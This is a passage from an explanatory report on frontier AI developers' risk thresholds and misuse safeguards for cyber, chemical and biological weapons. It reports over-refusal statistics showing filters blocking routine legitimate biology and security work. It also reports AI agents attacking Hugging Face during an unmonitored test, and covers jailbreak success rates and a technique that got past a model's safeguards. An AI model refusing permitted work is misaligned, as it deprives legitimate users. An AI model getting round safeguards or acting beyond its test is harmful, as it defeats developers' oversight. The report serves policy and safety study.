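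The baselines differ too. For CB-2, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI of 2023, while for High, OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. Help that chatbots could already give in 2023 therefore counts towards High but not CB-2.

### What a model can do, or what harm would follow

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes what would happen in the world if people had the model. Suppose a hypothetical model lets criminals break into 1,000 more company networks a year at a cost of $500,000 each, adding $500 million in harm a year. If software makers then repair most of the flaws it exploits and extra break-ins fall to 100 a year, the same model adds $50 million in harm.

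The repairs don't change the model's abilities, so if it was above OpenAI's High threshold, it probably still is. Under Google DeepMind's wording, it might fall below the threshold. Conversely, a model that can do nothing new may still add a great deal of harm if it is so cheap that ten times as many criminals use it.

A threshold based on harm is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to apply. Tests on cyber ranges don't measure how many criminals will use a model or what each victim will lose, and Google DeepMind's threshold gives no figure for "severe scale". Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

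Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. They also think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, so the companies could set a common minimum at that level. The other two companies have no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

The distinction is less clear for biological weapons. To apply OpenAI's High threshold, someone has to judge how much more a novice can do with the model than with older tools, which is already a judgement about uplift. Anthropic's thresholds each combine an attacker, an ability and a level of damage.

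### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack would have had to do about 20 times as much damage to meet that definition, and the Tokyo subway attack would count only if thousands of the injuries were grave. OpenAI deliberately set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It deals with lesser harms through its other safety measures.

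The test is whether a model has an ability that OpenAI has already linked to harm on the scale in the definition. Nobody has to show that the particular model would kill thousands of people.

In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified what those safeguards must be.

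OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a line. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's earlier policy had thresholds for all CBRN weapons, including one for help to state programmes with moderate resources. The current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. For one of these, CB-2, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and asks whether a model would let the team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The work has to include designing, testing and spreading the agent.

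When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it criticised its own thresholds, explaining that models had come close to the critical levels but nobody could establish whether they had crossed them. According to the Italian technology site Tuttotech, in *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. That made the thresholds poor red lines, because a company can't easily persuade the public or its competitors to act on an uncertain result.

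Anthropic revised CB-2 again in May "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the February wording, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team backed by experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. "Significantly help" is vague, since almost any good model saves a scientist some time. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace the scarce expert. A model could now save such a team months of work and still fall below the threshold if the team still had to recruit that expert.

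The required damage also fell, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. The new threshold therefore requires more help from the model but covers less severe harm. It is also easier to apply, because specialists can at least judge whether a model does what they do. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this. CB-1 still depends on the word "significantly", which has no number attached.

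Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. The first version of its policy required it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At CB-2, it plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters and monitoring, to more kinds of request, and to advise governments on how to detect the threat. It recommends that the industry go further and make it unlikely that even a well-funded attacker could reliably get round the safeguards or steal the model, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard by itself.

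Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections could set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A model that crossed CB-2 but not that threshold would not trigger a promised delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

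### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic listed as a danger models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. It set no threshold for them, acknowledging that neither the exact threshold nor the necessary safeguards were clear. Anthropic removed the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues object that it did so without settling the question it had postponed.

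The current policy gives no explanation specific to cyber, but its scope suggests one. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most cyberattacks do far less damage. The difficulty Anthropic admitted in 2025 may also have contributed, since hacking ability increases gradually and there is no obvious point at which a useful security tool becomes a dangerous weapon.

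Neither reason is entirely convincing. A model that could shut down essential services in many places at once might well destabilise global systems. OpenAI also wrote a cyber threshold despite the same difficulty.

Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability and reports the results, but it hasn't published a commitment that a certain result will lead to a certain safeguard. It must publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for chemical and biological weapons, dangerous behaviour by the model itself, or automated research. A jump in hacking ability alone doesn't require one.

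### The test of April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had GPT-5.5, both with unusually strong hacking skills. The available tests were too small to show which was better. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so its framework required safeguards against misuse before release. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

Although only GPT-5.5 had crossed a formal line, OpenAI put it on general sale with safeguards, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work.

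OpenAI can release a model that reaches its High threshold if it decides that its safeguards are good enough, and in this case it decided they were. With a formal threshold, outsiders know that the company must make this judgment, but the company can still reach the conclusion that lets it sell the product.

Formal thresholds make it easier to hold a company to account. Anthropic had none that covered its decision not to release Mythos Preview to everyone, so the decision depended on its leaders' judgment at the time. A general release would have broken no published promise, and critics would have had to argue from scratch that the model was dangerous. With a threshold, critics can at least ask whether the company did what it said it would do. That protection is limited because a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

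### Which thresholds have models reached?

The table lists the main cases where OpenAI or Anthropic declared that a model had reached a threshold, or applied the safeguards as if it had.

| Date | Model | Domain and level | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN; the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3 | Applied as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical; High | Treated as High as a precaution |
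| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber; High | Treated as High as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Cyber; Critical | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber; Critical | Threshold met |
| 30 October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Cyber; Critical. Biological and chemical; High | Same cyber rating as GPT-6 Astra, whose weights it shares |

The first three entries were precautionary. ChatGPT agent, which could operate a browser and other software, is typical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but could no longer be confident that it couldn't. The dates therefore show when companies no longer had enough evidence that their models were safe, which may be well before the models became dangerous.

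In June 2025, as its models approached a High rating in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing. It later cited this as a precedent when the first Critical rating seemed near.

A company may also hold back a model for reasons not on such a list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

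### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. By 1 September it had enough evidence to say that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The evidence came mostly from attacks on real software. OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack that reached the computer running the browser. It also reported that Astra had combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

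These are serious results, but OpenAI's threshold requires a model to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company described only a few. OpenAI must have judged that a model able to defeat one good browser and one good operating system could defeat many other systems. That is plausible because both are among the hardest targets in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range later provided some support for the other half of the threshold.

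OpenAI's promise to halt development is harder to assess. In August it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

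The process took 27 days from the first warning. OpenAI announced the rating and the safeguards together, so no model was ever officially Critical without approved safeguards. One can read this as the framework working as intended, since the warning came early and the company delayed a valuable product. A sceptic would say that OpenAI controlled the date of the declaration and could therefore ensure that the halt never applied. The public record is consistent with both readings.

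### The framework OpenAI said it would change

On 18 August, between the warning and the declaration, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework. It wanted to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and release, and to account for what future models could do. Constantin reported that most of the existing framework dated from December 2023.

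The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in OpenAI's framework. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

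By mid-November OpenAI had not replaced its April 2025 wording, which still applied. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documents before certain kinds of frontier training run continue, and said the company was still working on a framework for these practices. On 18 November OpenAI described a process in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company had therefore changed much of what it does without publishing new thresholds.

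The thresholds may also need to change. GPT-6 Astra already has the highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, so a model far better at hacking would get the same rating. In cybersecurity, OpenAI can therefore no longer use the framework to determine when a new model needs stronger protection than the last one.

### Why did cyber reach the top level first?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and in cybersecurity in February 2026. Cybersecurity reached Critical about seven months later, while biology was still at High when GPT-Rosalind-6 came out, 15 months after ChatGPT agent.

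This is partly because developers train models intensively to write software, and hacking uses many of the same skills. A model can train on millions of programming attempts because a computer can check within seconds whether a program works, while biological designs take longer to check. When OpenAI warned about Astra, it reported large advances in both programming and cybersecurity.

Biology also depends on physical work. One way for a model to reach Critical there is to carry out the whole process through connected equipment, which requires robotic laboratories.

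Biological tests cover only part of an attack, so a model might also cross the biological line without producing a result as clear as Astra's working attack on a browser. OpenAI reduces this problem by acting when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level, but this works only if its tests are good enough to reveal that possibility.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is higher for biology than for cyber. The biological threshold describes weapons that could kill millions of people, while the cyber threshold describes the ability to break into well-defended systems, which could lead to a catastrophe but wouldn't always. If OpenAI had required evidence of a threat to millions of lives in both domains, GPT-6 Astra might well have stayed at High in cyber. Its rating therefore shows that AI has advanced further towards OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber than in biology, but not that a cyberattack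 is now the greater danger.

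## Can developers block misuse without blocking legitimate work?

How well developers can block misuse without blocking legitimate work depends on how much harmful and legitimate requests overlap. In biology the overlap is fairly small, because most of the subject has nothing to do with weapons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a 542-question test, written by 15 experts, of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer legitimate ones. Models should refuse to answer 249 of the questions for anyone, because they ask for the most dangerous information. They should always answer another 144, some of which come close to a dangerous topic but are harmless. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, and SecureBio thinks models should answer them only for verified researchers.

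Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use questions, because an attacker can claim a medical purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

Much more of cybersecurity than of biology is dual use, because attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws and differ in what they do with them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company used its GPT-5.6-Cyber model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and told Google about them. A criminal could have made the same request and kept the flaws secret. Developers can therefore block much dangerous biology by topic, but in cybersecurity they often need to know who is asking.

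Chemistry lies in between. Some weapons content has no legitimate use, but toxicologists and drug developers have to study poisonous compounds. The 2022 toxicity experiment used a model built to find safe drugs.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can leave texts on dangerous subjects out of the training data. The model's weights then lack that knowledge, whereas a filter on the model's inputs or outputs works only while the developer controls the model. But legitimate specialists lose the knowledge too, and the developer can't restore it for them by switching off a filter.

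Filtering training data suits biology best, because the most dangerous material is a small, specialised part of the literature. Even there, a capable model might work out some of what is missing from general biology, or read it in a document the user supplies. In chemistry, developers could leave out writing about weapons but not the general principles of how compounds react, which every chemist needs.

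The method is least promising in cybersecurity. Hacking uses much the same skills as ordinary programming, and a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be worse at writing secure code. Such a model could also rediscover many kinds of flaw by practising on programs.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic sells one model in two versions that differ mainly in these safeguards, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos has some safeguards removed and is for vetted users.

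Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model instead. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which in its tests cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could then help with most everyday health and school questions, but Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's announcement does not include a figure for how many dangerous requests the new filter misses.

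Even a good filter blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones (these numbers are invented). Out of ten million requests, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 200,000 harmless ones. Reducing the number of harmless requests blocked by 85 per cent would still leave about 30,000.

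Two tests of biology safeguards found very different refusal rates for legitimate work. SecureBio tested 52 models and found that almost all of them answered almost every harmless question, and none answered fewer than 75 per cent. On the dangerous and dual-use questions, the most cautious model refused nearly all and the least cautious refused under 10 per cent. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that hid a hazard inside a fictional project. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hidden hazards.

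LatchBio thinks the safeguards react to vocabulary. Its researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen". With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent. The reaction to vocabulary probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, since SecureBio's dangerous questions were openly dangerous and its harmless ones were short questions, not professional research. Some of LatchBio's routine tasks might also fall into SecureBio's dual-use group, which SecureBio thinks models should refuse to help the public with.

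Safeguards seem to work best against a novice who asks directly for something dangerous, and less well against a trained scientist who can describe the work as ordinary research, as several users in Anthropic's biological cases did. But in a Scale AI study of beginners who used AI for biology tasks, nearly 90 per cent reported no meaningful barrier to getting dual-use information.

Developers can sometimes block more misuse without refusing more legitimate requests. In the three months while SecureBio was finishing its study, Google added a filter that made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse almost 30 per cent more on the set of dangerous questions, with no effect on its answers to harmless ones. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro became less cautious. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to publish false-alarm rates measured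 on shared tests and to report separately on each version of a model they offer.

The same trade-off is much harsher in cybersecurity. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as building a working attack from several flaws. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, built from the same model for approved security teams, completed 95 per cent. Some of the standard model's refusals are correct, since a criminal would want the same help, but professionals testing their own company's defences are refused too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer it knew of had cyber safeguards that were both strong and precise enough for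 a general release of its most capable hacking model.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards on that model block 60 per cent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before, partly because users may now look for software flaws, though not develop attacks that exploit them. This helps defenders who only need to know what to repair, but also attackers who can write the attack themselves or get another model to do it.

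### How often do the safeguards fail?

A determined user may try to trick a model into helping, which is known as jailbreaking. The AI security company Gray Swan tests how often this works for requests about chemical and biological weapons. It calls an attack that gets past the safeguards a "break", and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt. The table shows the results for three models from November 2026. The last two columns show the chance of at least one break in 20 attempts, calculated as if the attempts were independent.

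| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 20 attempts | Biological, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 69% | 72% |

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one for somebody who keeps trying. The true figures for 20 attempts could be lower, because a safeguard that stops one attack may stop similar ones, or the developer may notice and ban the user. The attacker's skill matters too. Gray Swan also runs public contests in breaking models, and by its published count, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke one.

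All three models resisted requests about chemical weapons slightly better than requests about biological ones, although developers test chemical capabilities less. The two tests use different requests, so this may not mean that the chemical safeguards are stronger. Break rates also don't measure how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

Differences between developers matter more, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the task. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of four developers' models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

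A safeguard that holds in testing may still fail later. According to Insurance Journal (2026), outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that generally defeats the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model identify software flaws. The trade publication ERP Today reports in *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* that on 12 June the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to shut out all users for a time because it couldn't check their nationality quickly enough. It later said that an improved filter blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5.1 now lets the public search for software flaws, which is the ability the researchers had unlocked in Fable 5.

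### Monitoring accounts over time

A month of requests from one account may look suspicious even if each request looks innocent on its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Other users can then keep more freedom than if one strict rule applied to everyone.

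Their main drawback is reduced privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to check for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Many hospitals, banks and government agencies would rather not leave sensitive data with a supplier. Anthropic is developing a system that runs the checks on data in the customer's own storage. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers may continue without the 30-day retention.

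Monitoring produces clearer evidence in cybersecurity, because an agent's commands show which computers it attacked. But there is little time to act on it. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates got into more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. A biological project takes weeks or months, which gives investigators time, but the evidence may be ambiguous even after thousands of messages. If Danzig is right that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, a chemical attacker might need fewer conversations than a biological one, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

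Banned users can regain access, as one operator in Anthropic's biological cases did within days. Attackers who use stolen accounts are also harder to spot.

### Who gets trusted access?

When a developer can't tell from a request's content whether it is legitimate, it can vet the person making it. Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the developer withholds from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

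OpenAI started with a broader programme. In February 2026 it introduced automated identity checks for individual security workers. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced plans to admit thousands of them and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

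The life-science programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to show that the research fits its mission, to name someone who watches for insider threats, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI companies can "piggyback" on the safety procedures that drug companies already have.

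| Programme | Who qualifies | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Organisations that run essential infrastructure or maintain critical software | Mythos Preview for defensive work, later Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that pass vetting | Advanced cyber abilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, among others |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments doing authorised defensive work | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
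| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals can't apply | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations with a verifiable identity and research purpose | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work; GPT-Rosalind has its own application |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

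OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, gives users less additional access as the models improve. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it usually leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6 Astra and always does on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even on GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue raised the completion rate for advanced requests, the most sensitive work, only from 1.5 to 2 per cent. Independent researchers therefore can't get the most useful help through the normal application.

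None of these programmes is designed for chemists. Chemists who develop drugs may qualify as life scientists, but others face similar filters and have no obvious programme to apply to.

Vetting works best against outsiders with no credentials. It would have done little against the biodefence scientist to whom the FBI attributed the anthrax letters, because he had the background that a biology programme looks for. A state laboratory can also present a genuine research purpose. In biology, the trained people whom AI may help most are therefore also the most likely to gain approval. A criminal hacker has more trouble posing as a real company's security team, but he can steal an employee's account. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key since September 2026.

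The companies also have commercial reasons to approve customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers, including the US government, access to Astra's full hacking abilities. It declined to name the organisations involved, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had chosen well.

### Open weights

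Except for removing training data, these measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once users have downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor what they do, ban them or take the model back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that users can switch off external filters and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. They can also add harmful abilities, so the effect of removing training data may not last either.

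Most open models refuse few requests. The best of them refused less than half of SecureBio's dangerous and dual-use biology questions. Strict safeguards on closed models may push some legitimate users to open ones. A virologist whom Fable refuses can download an open model, and then nobody monitors how her laboratory uses it.

The protection that closed models' safeguards provide therefore depends on how far behind open models are. Epoch AI puts the overall lag at about four months, and SecureBio uses the same figure. Epoch's earlier estimate was six months to a year. AISI's June 2026 tests put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so if that lag holds, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI measured the lag on weaker models, and Astra was a large jump, so open models may take longer to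 catch up.

In cybersecurity, giving defenders a model even a few months before attackers can do lasting good. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws, so attackers can't exploit them once an open model is released. This protects only those who install the fixes in time.

In biology, keeping a model closed for four months helps only if others use the time to prepare, for example by improving vaccines or the checks that suppliers make. Open models may also catch up sooner in biology. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But that test may have been too easy to separate the two, and good answers alone did not get many novices through the laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial.

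The estimates don't cover chemistry separately. Aum Shinrikyo used a nerve agent that was already known, so a chemical attacker may not need the newest model. If an older open model provides enough information, safeguards on the latest closed models won't stop the attacker.

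## What stands in an attacker's way outside the model?

An attacker who gets help from an AI model still has to obtain materials or get into a network, avoid detection, and do harm that others can't quickly contain. Defences at these points don't depend on the model, so they also work against someone who uses an open-weight model.

| Domain | Defence | Who runs it | How complete it is in 2026 | How fast it works |
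|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | DNA synthesis screening | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Voluntary for many suppliers; the new US rule covers only federally funded buyers | Before the order ships |
| Biology | Disease surveillance | Hospitals, laboratories and public health agencies | Uneven between countries | Days to weeks after the first infections |
| Biology | Vaccines and treatments | Drug companies and governments | Exist for some known diseases, not for a new one | 326 days for the first COVID-19 vaccines |
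| Chemistry | Controls on ingredients and sites | Governments and chemical suppliers | Stricter for listed chemicals than for common ones; the US site programme has lapsed | Before the sale |
| Chemistry | Emergency response | Fire, ambulance and hospital services | Depends on local training and equipment | Minutes to hours |
| Cyber | Patching | Software makers write patches and owners install them | Many systems stay unpatched | Often days to write; sometimes months to install |
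| Cyber | Backups and recovery | Each organisation | Depends on the organisation | Hours to weeks |

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Screening matters for AI because a dangerous design can't hurt anyone until somebody turns it into physical material.

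Leading nucleic acid synthesis companies began regulating themselves in 2009, when they formed a consortium with a common screening protocol (The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, but in May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules (ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). While the replacement was overdue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

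The White House issued the new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

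The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the screening requirement to every supplier, and both chambers have bills on the subject.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the journal Science, quotes scientists who welcomed the policy but pointed to other gaps. The policy doesn't apply to machines already in use or to every way of altering DNA, and NIST may not get the money to enforce it. Drew Endy of Stanford University still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

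Rules in one country also leave foreign suppliers free to sell without checks. ChinaTalk reports that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. Suppliers with no American customers don't have that incentive.

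The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has a goal for 2030, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe. More than 80 per cent of providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80 per cent screen and that nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a company at random then has a 72 per cent chance of being caught:

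0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If a buyer tries three companies, at least one order gets through 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.72³), but at least one company catches him 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.28³). Refusing an order is therefore much less useful than refusing it and telling the police, which is why the new reporting duty matters. The calculation assumes that the buyer can't tell which companies are careless. Sentinel Bio wants governments and suppliers to preserve that uncertainty, because a buyer who knew which companies were careless could avoid the risk of being caught.

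### After an outbreak begins

If screening fails, doctors and laboratories have to notice that something unusual is making people ill. This can take weeks, because symptoms take time to appear and may look like those of a common disease. Catching the material earlier is also difficult. US border officers can seize suspect biological samples but have no standard procedure for identifying them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

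Medical defences work best against known agents that don't spread between people. After the anthrax letters of 2001, about 32,000 Americans took preventive antibiotics, and only 22 people became infected (Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). The drugs already existed, and each untreated case endangered only one person. Even so, cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

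A new contagious disease allows much less time. According to aghuff's *The Defender's Advantage*, the first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days, and an international coalition that funds vaccine development wants to cut this to 100. If each infected person infects two others, as in the earlier example, and each round of infection takes five days (an invented figure), the twentieth round brings more than a million new cases by day 100. Even a vaccine developed that quickly would come too late to prevent a large outbreak, so people would first have to slow the spread by isolating the sick, wearing masks and cleaning the air. The vaccine would help less if the pathogen changed as quickly as influenza does, because the two might no longer match.

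The United States has also cut funding for research into mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) urges Congress to restore the money, though its author co-founded an organisation that promotes mRNA medicines.

### Controlling chemicals

Chemical controls start with the ingredients, called precursors. Governments restrict trade in those most closely tied to weapons, and suppliers are supposed to question buyers who have no plausible use for them. Many precursors also have industrial uses, so a ban would stop legitimate production. A buyer can defeat a supplier's check with a false identity, and the Frontier Model Forum notes the same weakness in checks on buyers of biological materials and equipment.

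The United States lost part of its protection against theft and sabotage at chemical sites in July 2023, when Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire. Under the standards, CISA, the government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, could inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites, require them to improve their security, and have the names of people with access checked against a terrorism watch list. CISA can no longer enforce the standards, though other safety rules still apply and many companies kept their precautions. The lapse matters for AI misuse because a model's instructions for using a chemical are much more useful to somebody who can steal it.

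Emergency services have to respond to a chemical attack within minutes or hours. They move people away, remove contamination and give antidotes where these exist. More than 99 per cent of casualties in the Tokyo sarin attack survived, even counting deaths in later years, though the weakness of the attack may explain this as much as the treatment does. Responders don't have to trace everyone the victims later met, as they would with a contagious disease.

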